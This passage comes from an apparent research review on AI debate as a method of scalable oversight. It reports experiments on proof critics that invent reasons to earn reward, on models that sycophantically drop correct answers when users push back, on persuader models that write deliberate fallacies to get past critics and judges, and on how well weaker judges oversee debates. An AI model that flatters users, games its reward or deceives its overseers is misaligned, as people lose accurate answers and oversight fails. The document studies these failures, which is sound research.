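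False objections matter more when fewer of the solutions are wrong. Suppose a critic flags 70% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones. Given 1,000 solutions, 900 of them correct, it flags 70 wrong solutions and 180 correct ones, so only 28% of its 250 objections are valid. If half of the solutions were wrong, as in a debate with one right and one wrong side, 78% of its objections would be valid.

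Catching more of the wrong solutions can't raise the share of valid objections much. If the critic caught every wrong solution but still flagged 20% of the correct ones, 36% of its objections would be valid. If it still caught 70% of the wrong solutions but flagged only 5% of the correct ones, 61% would be valid.

If 90% of proofs were valid, the rates in the table imply that about 28% of GPT-5.5's rejections would be justified, compared with 54% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Both figures would probably be higher on proofs that were easier to judge. Claude misses most of the flaws, though, so which critic is better depends on whether missed flaws or false alarms do more harm.

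In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) did this calculation for a small model they had trained to tell true mathematical statements from false ones. It rejected 79% of the false statements but also 51.5% of the true ones. In a literature where 1% of statements are wrong, only about 1.5% of its objections would be correct. A model that objected to everything would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of false statements, and BrokenMath and the newer research version both use such tests to measure false proofs. On one such test, where the instruction was to disprove the statement, training raised the model's score from 40.4% to 86.9%. On a balanced set, the trained model rejected false statements only 27.5 percentage points more often than true ones.

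Training can also teach a critic to make up its reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues describe this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which covers a critic for proofs built by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Experts gave each proof a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic wrote an analysis ending in its own score s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. Suppose the experts give a proof 0 because its third step is false, and the critic gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in the fifth. The critic still gets the full reward of 1 because the scores agree.

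The remedy was a second critic, called a meta-verifier, which reads the first critic's analysis and checks whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. It was trained on analyses that experts had graded. The first critic's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so an accurate score with an invented reason could now get a reward of zero. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, so part of the gain could come from the first critic learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, whether or not they are correct.

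Shao and colleagues found that checking an alleged fault was easier than finding one. This is encouraging for debate, because the defender and the judge have the easier task when a persuader fabricates a critique. In the last two rounds of training, Shao's team used these checks in place of human graders. The system collected many analyses of each proof, had the meta-verifier vote on whether each alleged fault was real, and counted the proof as correct if it upheld none of them. But none of the allegations came from a critic trained to get false ones past the meta-verifier, which is what a persuader in a debate would try to do.

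Repeating the check helps only modestly. Kong and colleagues built their own critic, which accepts a proof only if eight separate readings approve it. On 94 proofs kept out of its training, this rule raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight readings had made independent mistakes, the critic would have rejected nearly every invalid proof and accepted only 19% of valid ones. Evidently it makes mostly the same mistakes each time. As a result, repeated checking rejects few additional correct proofs, but a persuader can exploit the critic's predictable errors.

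### Do stronger models make mistakes that are harder to find?

Larger models don't make refutation easier if their fallacies become subtler as fast as their critiques improve. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied this with early OpenAI models, mostly on summaries of texts instead of mathematics. People rated the critiques of larger models as more helpful. This held even when each model criticised its own answers, although larger models' answers were harder to criticise. The best model's critiques were still considerably less helpful than those people wrote.

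Hard2Verify provides a newer test on mathematics, in which the three models that wrote the solutions also checked them. All three caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than those of the other two. Claude found hardly any of the stronger models' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, both for GPT-5 and for Gemini itself, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini.

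Gemini's difficulty with its own mistakes fits other reports. *QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open research problems, first used one model to write and check proofs in separate conversations. The checking model could not see the reasoning behind the proof, but it had the same tendencies as the writing model and often missed subtle flaws. Shao and colleagues saw a stronger form of this problem when a model wrote and assessed a proof in a single reply. It tended to call the proof correct even where a separate critic easily found faults.

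### Why both roles need the same model

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking is easier than solving by having each of the three models check its own solutions. The share of steps a model judged correctly was almost always higher than the share it had written correctly. A critic that approved every step would have equal shares, so the higher share means the models flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. This compares checking with writing a correct solution, but debate depends on how hard it is to write a wrong solution that survives criticism.

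An experiment that compares building false solutions with refuting them needs deliberate fallacies and a critic, and its result depends heavily on which models fill the two roles. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover fooled a verifier that had a thousandth of its computing power, and GPT-5 did well at finding Claude Sonnet 4's errors. The capability gap between author and checker may explain both results better than the ease of lying or refuting does. For any one pair of models, each success rate also determines the other, since a fallacy survives whenever the critic misses it. The rates show which task is harder only if the two models are equally good at mathematics.

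Two models that write proofs equally well can differ widely as critics. On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote valid proofs 37.1% of the time. When judging proofs for the same problems, GPT-5.2 accepted 60.9% of the valid ones and Gemini accepted 99.5%. GPT-5.2 rejected 56.5% of the invalid proofs for the right reason, compared with 41.4% for Gemini. Across eleven models, skill at writing proofs correlated with skill at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), but only weakly with overall skill as a critic (0.21).

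Using one model in both roles removes these differences, but the two copies share the blind spots that the QED developers noticed, which favours the persuader. One copy would write fallacious solutions to a set of problems. Another would look for a flaw in each of these and in an equal number of correct solutions, without knowing which were which. Suppose the second copy locates the flaw in 70 of 100 fallacies and objects to 20 of 100 correct solutions. A persuader with the model's abilities would then get 30 fallacies past an equal critic, and would have 20 mistaken objections to correct solutions, all of which the model itself finds credible. The flawed proofs in the error-finding tests above were honest mistakes, so scores on those tests cannot replace a measurement of how many deliberate fallacies the model catches.

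## Can a model keep a correct answer when it is challenged with an invalid argument?

A defender has its own answer to protect, unlike a critic looking for the wrong step in somebody else's solution. In the sweets problem, the defender has to stick to 16 while the persuader keeps arguing for 8. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, found that ChatGPT often could not do this, even when the opposing argument was absurd.

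### Two copies of ChatGPT argue

Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, spring 2023) 600 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and kept the 464 it solved. ChatGPT then wrote a wrong solution to each. In the debate, one copy of ChatGPT, the defender, started from its correct solution, and another copy, the persuader, started from the wrong one. Each presented its solution, and they argued for two more rounds.

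Afterwards, ChatGPT read the conversation and reported whether the two sides had agreed, and on what answer. The defender failed if they had agreed on a wrong answer and succeeded otherwise, even if they had not agreed at all. Wang's team checked 20 conversations from each set of problems by hand and found that more than 97% of ChatGPT's reports on them were accurate.

The researchers told both copies to work out the correct answer together. They didn't tell the persuader that its solution was wrong, because they wanted to avoid the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading the questioner's posture and face. To keep the conversations close to ordinary use, they also didn't make the persuader aggressive, so it sometimes gave in quickly. To compensate, they ran each problem twice, once with the defender presenting its solution first and once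 with the persuader going first.

The table shows how often the defender failed on GSM8K and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. When GPT-4 was the defender, Wang and colleagues used 200 problems from each set and kept ChatGPT as the persuader.

| Defender and problems | Defender first | Persuader first | Failed in at least one order | Failed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 36.0% | 12.3% | 41.6% | 6.7% |
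| ChatGPT, PrOntoQA | 37.8% | 63.2% | 79.2% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 29.0% | 7.0% | 32.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4, PrOntoQA | 16.5% | 4.0% | 19.0% | 1.5% |

The 41.6% comes from the strictest way of counting, in which a problem is a failure if either of its two conversations went wrong. On average, 24.1% of individual conversations about GSM8K problems went wrong. On other subjects, the defender failed in at least one of the two conversations on 22.8% of the questions in one commonsense set and 95.9% of those in a navigation task.

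On GSM8K, ChatGPT failed about three times as often when it presented its solution first than when the persuader did, even though the starting solutions were the same in both orders. One likely reason is that the first to present is also the first to be contradicted, and ChatGPT tended to give way when contradicted. This doesn't explain the results on the logic problems, where ChatGPT failed more often when the persuader went first.

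ChatGPT failed as the defender in both orders on only 6.7% of the GSM8K problems. This is not much higher than the 4.4% (12.3% of 36.0%) expected if failures in the two orders were unrelated. The outcome seems to have depended more on how a particular conversation went than on the problem.

### Was ChatGPT unsure of its answers?

ChatGPT may have reached some of its correct answers by luck, and it would be unsurprising if it gave those up. To test this, Wang and colleagues had it solve each problem nine times with some randomness and used the share of correct solutions to measure its confidence. ChatGPT still failed to defend the correct answer in at least one order on 35.1% of the GSM8K problems where all nine solutions were correct. If uncertainty had been the main cause, that figure should have been close to zero.

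When asked outside any debate whether the wrong solutions were correct, ChatGPT rejected 64.0% of those for GSM8K. The defender still failed on 37.4% of the problems where ChatGPT had rejected the wrong solution. The figures imply a failure rate of about 49% on the problems where it had accepted the wrong solution, so recognising the fallacy beforehand helped only modestly.

The 64.0% also means that ChatGPT missed more than a third of the fallacies it had deliberately written, even though it could solve the problems. Wang and colleagues did not report how often it rejected correct solutions, so even the 64.0% may overstate its ability as a critic.

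The researchers then read 30 of the GSM8K failures. In half of them, the defender apologised and accepted what the persuader had said. In one problem, guests ate 18 of 66 brownies, and the defender correctly answered that 48 were left. The persuader replied that 66 brownies were "equivalent to 660 individual brownies", so 480 were left. The defender apologised and thanked the persuader for the correction.

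In another 30% of the failures, the defender made valid objections to minor points but overlooked the main error. In a problem about baking for a class, the correct answer was 3 cupcakes and the persuader argued for 6. The defender noticed that the persuader's numbers came to 18 treats when the class needed only 10, which is enough to refute the answer, but concluded in the same message that there were 6 cupcakes. In the remaining 20%, the defender misunderstood the persuader and criticised the wrong thing.

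### Persuaded, or trained to agree?

These failures could mean that the persuader made its wrong solution look convincing and the defender could not find a good enough reply. This would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The failures could also come from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users whether or not the users are right. In that case the quality of the argument matters little, and the defender gives way because it learned to do so in training.

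The brownie example supports the second reading, since a model that can do the sum has no reason to find 480 plausible. The comparison with GPT-4 supports it too. GPT-4 solved 89.8% of the GSM8K problems unaided, against 77.3% for ChatGPT, and faced a weaker persuader, but it still failed on 32.0% of those it had solved, so being better at arithmetic did not make it much more likely to keep a correct answer. But on the logic problems, its failure rate was only a quarter of ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT may have struggled to follow the argument there.

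Wang and colleagues thought the failures came from both ChatGPT's training and its lack of understanding. Its formulaic apologies made them suspect that the training had included many conversations in which a person points out a mistake and the model admits it. A model can learn from these to apologise whenever someone objects, even if it cannot see what the mistake was. Likewise, a model trained to stand firm without understanding why its answer is correct will learn to defend it on the wrong cues. The researchers could not check this explanation because they had no access to ChatGPT's inner workings.

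The experiment also differs from the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed because the defender was in effect its own judge, and the persuader won as soon as the defender agreed with it. Wang and colleagues noted that they could have reduced the failure rate to zero by telling the defender always to disagree, but they didn't, because the defender would no longer have been trying to find the correct answer. That instruction would be reasonable in a debate with a separate judge, whose job is to find the correct answer. The 41.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often a false argument would win such a debate.

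The conversations allow a rough comparison between the two sides. Both copies had the same training and instructions, so sycophancy should have made the persuader as ready to give in as the defender. Wang and colleagues found that more than 95% of conversations ended in agreement. If this holds for GSM8K, at least 71% of the conversations there ended on the correct answer and 24.1% on a wrong one, so the correct side prevailed about three times as often. On the logic problems, 50.5% ended on a wrong answer, so the correct side had no advantage.

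Sycophancy can explain why so many conversations ended in a concession, but not why the persuader conceded more often than the defender on GSM8K. But the correct side's advantage may be partly due to unconvincing false arguments. ChatGPT wrote only one wrong solution per problem, and many of its arguments were as weak as the one about the brownies.

### The same argument as a reply and as a comparison

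A better way to tell persuasion from sycophancy is to keep the argument fixed and change how it reaches the model. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, did this with eight chat models, using multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic, medicine and a range of academic subjects. For each model, they collected questions that another model had answered differently. They chose the questions so that the tested model's first answer was correct on about half of them and the other model's answer was correct on the rest.

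Kim and Khashabi then used the other model's reasoning as the challenge. In one condition, they presented it as a user's reply to the tested model's answer. In another, they showed the tested model both answers in a single prompt and asked it to pick the more accurate one. They also tried replies with less reasoning and replies in a more casual tone. The table shows how often the models switched to the other answer, averaged over all eight.

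| Form of the challenge | Switched from a correct answer | Switched from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Reply with the full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Reply with half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Reply with only the answer, neutrally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual reply naming one point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% |
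| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

When the challenge included the full reasoning, models gave up a correct answer 45.2% of the time if it came as a reply and 31.1% of the time if they compared the two answers. GPT-4.1's rate was 23.5% after a reply and 13.4% in the comparison, and the rate for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was 80.3% and 43.4%. Only GPT-4o mini switched more often in the comparison (35.7%, against 26.8% after a reply). On average, the conversational form therefore added about 14 percentage points to the rate.

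The other 31 points are harder to attribute to sycophancy, because the models chose the wrong argument even though no user had objected to anything. This is evidence that false arguments can be convincing in themselves, although the test made them more likely to succeed. It used only questions on which two models disagreed, which tend to be difficult, and some of the correct first answers may have been lucky guesses.

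Models showed sycophancy most clearly when the reply contained no argument. They abandoned a correct answer 16.4% of the time when they were given only a different answer and asked to assess it, and 75.7% of the time when they were told "The answer should be C". Neither reply gives a reason to switch, so almost all of the difference comes from the wording. Some models may have taken the second reply as an instruction, or as a correction from somebody who knew the answer.

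Every form of challenge still moved models away from wrong answers more often than from correct ones. If exactly half of the first answers are correct, the rates in the table imply that the correct answer wins about 61% of disagreements after a full reply, 62% in the comparison and 59% after the blunt assertion. But these figures assume that the challenger is right half of the time. A persuader always argues for the wrong answer, so models can only switch away from correct answers, and they would keep the correct answer in less than a quarter of cases after being told "The answer should be C".

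The quality of the reasoning also mattered. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both arguments in 319 of the disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenge scored 0.9 points higher than the original answer when the tested model had switched, and 2.6 points lower when it had not. The researchers also noticed that these models, unlike ChatGPT in 2023, seldom apologised and instead changed or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. That makes sycophancy harder to recognise, because a concession can look like a reasoned change of mind.

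Sycophancy may also help explain why GPT-5 "proved" some of the false statements in BrokenMath even when it could solve the original problems, since a model that goes along with a request for a proof has to write one.

### Arguments without a disagreeing user

Kim and Khashabi asked questions on many subjects and did not report separate results for mathematics. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) does report them, and its test is closer to Wang's. It tested seven models on 2,052 exam questions from MMLU. Each model wrote arguments for the wrong options, with instructions not to hedge or cast doubt on them. In a new session, the model answered the question. If it was correct, it then read one of these arguments and answered again.

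The researchers tried to remove social pressure, so nobody in the conversation disagreed with the model or claimed to know better. They told the model only that "this reasoning supports another choice" and asked for the correct answer given the new reasoning. That wording is still somewhat leading because it suggests that the new reasoning should change something.

The rate of switching ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. GPT-5.1 switched 23.4% of the time. When the prompt included a claim that GPT-5.1 had written the argument in an earlier session, its rate rose to 30.4%. The argument was the same, so this claim must have made it more persuasive.

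Mathematics was among the subjects in which models most often kept their correct answers. Averaged over the seven models and all conditions, they abandoned 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics, 25.8% in high-school mathematics, 30.4% in college mathematics and 34.9% in abstract algebra. On questions about moral disputes, they abandoned 80.8%. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a plausible counter-argument is harder to write when a problem has a single checkable answer. In support of this, false arguments worked better in the subjects where models were more willing to write them.

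Models that were more willing to write false arguments were not more easily persuaded by them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 41.3% of the requests to argue for a wrong option but gave way to nearly every argument it read. GPT-5.1 refused only 0.1% of the requests and was among the models more likely to keep a correct answer.

Longer arguments had mixed effects. GPT-5.1 abandoned its correct answer in response to 25.1% of the one-sentence arguments and 21.3% of the ten-sentence ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two smaller Qwen models did so about ten percentage points more often when the arguments were longer. If both patterns are real, a longer false argument is more likely to persuade a weak model but gives a capable one more to refute.

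A persuader that can choose among arguments does better than these averages suggest. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the argument that had persuaded the most models. With these arguments, Qwen3.5-9B switched answers 69.4% of the time, up from 45.8%, while GPT-5.1's rate rose only from 21.3% to 23.6%, which again could be chance. They chose the arguments using the same models' earlier responses, so the results probably overstate the effect somewhat.

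### Do reasoning models hold firmer?

Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Other tests suggest that reasoning makes models considerably more likely to keep their answers when challenged. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models eight successive challenges on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The challenges, none of which contained an argument, included "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to what most people think and the suggestion of a particular wrong answer.

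Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode. GPT-5.1 gave a wrong answer at some point on only 33 of the 578 questions it had first answered correctly (5.7%). The exception, Claude 4.5, did so on 347 of 664 (52%), although it often returned to the correct answer later. Reasoning therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep a correct answer, and differences in how companies train their models may matter as much.

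The model's confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it would keep that answer. Li and colleagues estimated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Answers in the least confident third changed 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for those in the most confident third. Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern with ChatGPT, although its answers changed much more often.

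The most direct evidence for mathematics comes from a later paper by the same three researchers, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), which applied eight similar challenges to 700 GSM8K problems. With its reasoning mode on, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 4.3% of cases, even though two of the challenges suggested specific wrong numbers. The researchers did not test the model on GSM8K with reasoning off, but on general-knowledge questions, turning reasoning on lowered the rate from 30.1% to 12.0%.

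When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer on general-knowledge questions, its working still arrived at the correct one about half of the time. On GSM8K, this happened in 8 of 25 switches (32%). In one case, the user asked "Are you sure?", and the model reasoned its way back to the correct option, C, but then answered D. In such cases the persuader has not refuted anything, and anyone who read the working would find the correct answer there.

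These mismatches fit sycophancy better than persuasion, but they are not easy to repair. Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match its working whenever the two disagreed. On the general-knowledge questions, 56% of these rewrites did harm and only 13% corrected an error. After several challenges, the working mentioned the user's wrong answer as well as the correct one, and the rewrite often used the wrong one. On GSM8K the method made almost no difference.

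In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, Chang (2026) tested a separate model that checked whether each answer followed from the working and sent it back if not. The test used GSM8K problems in which the user claimed to have calculated the answer and gave a wrong number. With the checker, the system accepted none of the wrong suggestions and still accepted 88% of correct ones. When a model criticised its own answers instead, it still accepted 7–9% of the wrong suggestions.

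Training can also make some models firmer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, trained several models on examples of failed resistance to persuasion, using factual, medical and social questions instead of mathematics. After training, GPT-4o mini kept its answer 98.6% of the time, while Llama models still did so less than 14% of the time. A model that never gives way will also keep its wrong answers, which is acceptable for a debater with an assigned side but not for an assistant working without a judge.

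### How far have the 2023 rates changed?

Chang provides the closest comparison between an old and a new model on the same mathematics test. On 500 GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in Wang's experiment, adopted the user's wrong number 24% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 11.4% of the time, sometimes after working out the correct answer. However, the user gave the number before the model answered, so the test measures resistance to a suggestion rather than defence of an existing answer.

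The improvement may not extend to harder problems. On the 100 GSM8K problems with the longest solutions, GPT-3.5 never adopted the wrong number, while newer models did so 8% of the time. Chang argues that a model needs some skill to construct a justification for a wrong answer, and that GPT-3.5 lacked it on these problems, of which it could solve only 43%. This is weak evidence because it covers only 100 problems, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable models always hold their answers more firmly.

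Wang's 36.0% for a defender who speaks first looks out of date compared with these results. Sycophancy on easy arithmetic has fallen by about half on Chang's test, and Qwen3-32B's 4.3% after eight challenges suggests a much larger fall for models that reason before they answer. In half of the 2023 failures that Wang's team read, the model simply conceded, so a model that no longer concedes under pressure should avoid many of them.

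It is less clear how much better models have become at withstanding an actual argument. The challenges that Qwen3-32B resisted contained no worked solution, so it had nothing to refute. Nikeghbal and colleagues used written arguments and found that models abandoned 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics. However, they switched reasoning off and included several small models in the average. GPT-5.1 probably did better than that average, since it kept its correct answers more often than most of the others across all subjects.

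A full rerun of Wang's experiment would give a reasoning model a carefully built fallacy and let a persuader defend it over several rounds. Grade-school problems would no longer be a hard test, because a current model can redo the whole calculation in its reply and see that its answer was right. Debate is meant for questions whose answers are harder to check. In Nikeghbal's test, the rate of abandoned answers was about one and a half times as high in college mathematics as in elementary mathematics, and a model working near the limit of its ability is less able to confirm a step that the persuader disputes.

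## Does the debater with the correct answer win before a weaker judge?

A defender that keeps its answer still has to persuade the judge to accept it. The simplest test assigns the correct answer to one model and a wrong answer to another, and uses both models as released, without training them to win debates. The best-known experiment of this kind, from 2024, supported the debate proposal. Most later tests on mathematics, and on other problems that the judge can read, have had less favourable results.

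### When only the debaters can read the text

Khan and colleagues used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, which the judge could not read. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds in at most 150 words a turn. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy that had not read the story picked the most persuasive. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text exactly as verified. The judge was told to trust only those.

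Model judges picked the correct answer in 76% of debates and human judges in 88%. Given only the question and the two answers, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. In consultancy, where a single model argues unopposed, the figures were 54% and 78%.

Both debaters were copies of the same model, so 76% and 88% correspond to truth advantages of 52 and 76 percentage points. With the model judges, the truth advantage was about zero before the debate, so the debate produced nearly all of the 52 points.

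Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were. They built 20 debaters from four models and rated them in a tournament. Some debaters chose among many drafts or revised their arguments after criticism. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating. In consultancy, the judge was right less often when the consultant was more persuasive, because selecting for persuasive arguments helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with correct ones. The debate result was encouraging for debate as a training method, since training that rewards winning should also produce more persuasive debaters.

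The correct debater could have done even better. When human judges got a debate wrong, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases and had not properly answered its opponent in 26%. In 25% of cases, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence (some mistakes had several causes).

### When the judge can read the problem too

Khan and colleagues had already seen debate fail when no text was hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse on nine of ten question sets than the best method of having GPT-4 answer alone. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also failed to improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2, on MMLU exam questions. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 did not weigh arguments well enough.

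Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2024. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five of the question sets were text problems with nothing hidden from the judges, including the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and the logic problems of PrOntoQA. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro had written 32 short programs per problem. One debater defended a program that gave the right answer, and the other defended one that gave a wrong answer. The wrong solutions were therefore ordinary mistakes, not fallacies designed to deceive.

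Across these five sets, debate beat consultancy, but there is only thin evidence that it beat the judge working alone. One of the four judges, GPT-3.5, was modestly more accurate after a debate than without one (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate after a debate, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could easily have been chance (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

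In these debates, all five debaters that Kenton's team rated earned a higher Elo rating when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one. But where nothing was hidden from the judge, this advantage was not clearly larger for more persuasive debaters. The main judge for these ratings, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could answer many of the questions itself, so some of the advantage probably came from the judge's own knowledge.

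A small replication used only GSM8K. The experimenters generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions and paired them with the correct ones. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acted as debaters, and four acted as judges: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Debate did not consistently beat the judge alone and beat consultancy only slightly. More persuasive debaters no longer made the judges more accurate.

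The ratings in the replication also depended on which model judged. The GPT-3.5 judge most often chose the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge most often chose the larger Llama 2 13B. If judges favour arguments that resemble their own writing, a debater's rating partly measures that resemblance, which would weaken any link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

The debaters also did little refuting in these tests. Each debater in the replication argued only once, and Kenton's team computed its ratings from opening arguments alone. In the sweets problem, the judge would see one solution that ends in 16 and another that ends in 8, and perhaps nobody would point out that the second takes a third of the wrong number. Kenton's main comparison had three rounds, but cutting these to one made no significant difference. Either the later rounds contained few useful objections or the judges could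 not use them.

The first explanation has some support. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports dropping debates between two proposers because models judged only on their final answers had no incentive to engage with each other.

One experiment on GSM8K favoured debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) tested five debaters on 100 problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Two of the debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate rewarded arguing for the truth more than any other method tested, and the reward grew with the debaters' persuasiveness. This is hard to reconcile with the replication, though the judge, the debaters and the measure of success all differed, and the researchers called their experiment small and demonstrative. It is a reason not to treat the negative result on GSM8K as settled.

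### Why judge accuracy is only an indirect measure

Most of these experiments report how often the judge was right. That number also depends on what the judge already knew, how hard the debater with the wrong answer tried, and whether the debaters were equally skilled.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a judge who believes whatever a single model tells it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on GSM8K, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

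They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after a model argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after the same model argues for that one. The difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. A positive difference means the model scores higher when it argues for the true answer.

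When two identical models argue at the same time, the judge reads the same debate whichever one argues for the true answer. The score difference and judge accuracy therefore measure the same thing in such a debate. They don't in consultancy, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to comparing debate with consultancy on accuracy alone.

A debate can make the judge less accurate and still leave the correct side with a large truth advantage. If a judge is right 85% of the time without a debate and 79% after one, the advantage falls only from 70 points to 58.

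Accuracy can also stay the same when debate changes many of the judge's answers. Suppose a judge alone gets 80 of 100 problems right, and the debates correct 12 of the 20 mistakes but talk the judge out of 12 of the 80 correct answers. Accuracy is still 80%, but the correct side won 60% of the debates in which it had to change the judge's mind, while the wrong side won only 15% of the debates in which it had to do so. Reporting only total accuracy would leave out this difference, which bears most directly on whether lies are harder to defend than to refute.

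Kenton and colleagues found such a trade-off when they looked at which answer the debater model would have chosen for itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 84% of the time on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges were much better at rejecting its wrong choices in debate than in consultancy, where it had no opponent, but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. For the strongest judge, the two effects roughly cancelled out. This suggests that an opponent can expose errors but also cast doubt on correct answers.

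The wrong side's effort matters because a debater that reveals its answer is wrong, as early chat models often did, makes the judge look accurate. Skill also matters: in the exam-question debates in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025), the small model Mistral 7B had the official answer but won only 10% of the time against the much stronger DeepSeek V3.

### A quotation is easier to check than a step

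The verified quotations probably explain much of the contrast between the two settings. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, judges became less accurate because the wrong side could lie more easily. Judges were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both, so on balance the debaters' own words helped the wrong side. The 76% result therefore mainly shows that judges benefit from evidence debaters cannot forge, and is weaker support for the idea that one debater can refute another's lie through argument.

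Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their results were limited to debates with verifiable evidence. Without such evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

If the debaters could read the sweets problem but the judge could not, the defender could quote the words "a third of the rest", and the program would confirm the quotation. But if the judge has already read the problem, the quotation can only point out the right words, and the judge still has to do the reasoning.

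A weaker judge may be bad at the reasoning needed to decide a mathematics debate. For example, the infinite sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … equals about 0.69, but a persuader can add the same terms in a different order and get half that, about 0.35. The defender objects that changing the order can change the total of an infinite sum, and the persuader replies that the order never matters. A judge who knows only finite sums will find the persuader more sensible, and the defender has no text to quote in response.

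A good defender could still win by turning the objection into something the judge can check. The defender could point out that the running totals in the original order are 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58 and so on, and never fall below 0.5, so the answer cannot be 0.35. To do this, the defender has to know where the flaw is and also find a test that the judge can carry out.

Sometimes the judge fails even when the problem is easy. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. The debates were about PrOntoQA problems, which ask for simple deductions from statements such as "Fae is a cat". The researchers had made the false solutions by swapping "is" and "is not", so each step was short and each solution contained a definite flaw. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of the 12 debates, and poor debating by the correct side caused only one loss.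 The debater with the correct answer had often identified the flaw.

This small sample suggests that the correct side often refuted the false argument but lost because the judge failed to act on the refutation. But the researchers picked only debates that the correct side had lost, so the sample cannot show how often debaters find the flaw in general.

It is unclear why the judge did so badly. By default, Kenton's judges had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which is a poor way to check a deduction. But letting them reason first tended to lower their accuracy. The researchers suspected that weaker judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning. They also noted that models are trained mostly to answer questions, not to judge debates, so some training in judging might help.

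More capable judges seem to benefit more from debates. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) staged debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. As models' general capability increased, debaters' success stayed level but judges' success rose. More capable judges are also more likely to know the answers already, so only part of that rise may come from following the arguments better.

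### People and newer models as judges

Two studies from 2026 tested people as judges. Neither used mathematics, so they are better evidence about how people judge than about how hard it is to refute a false proof.

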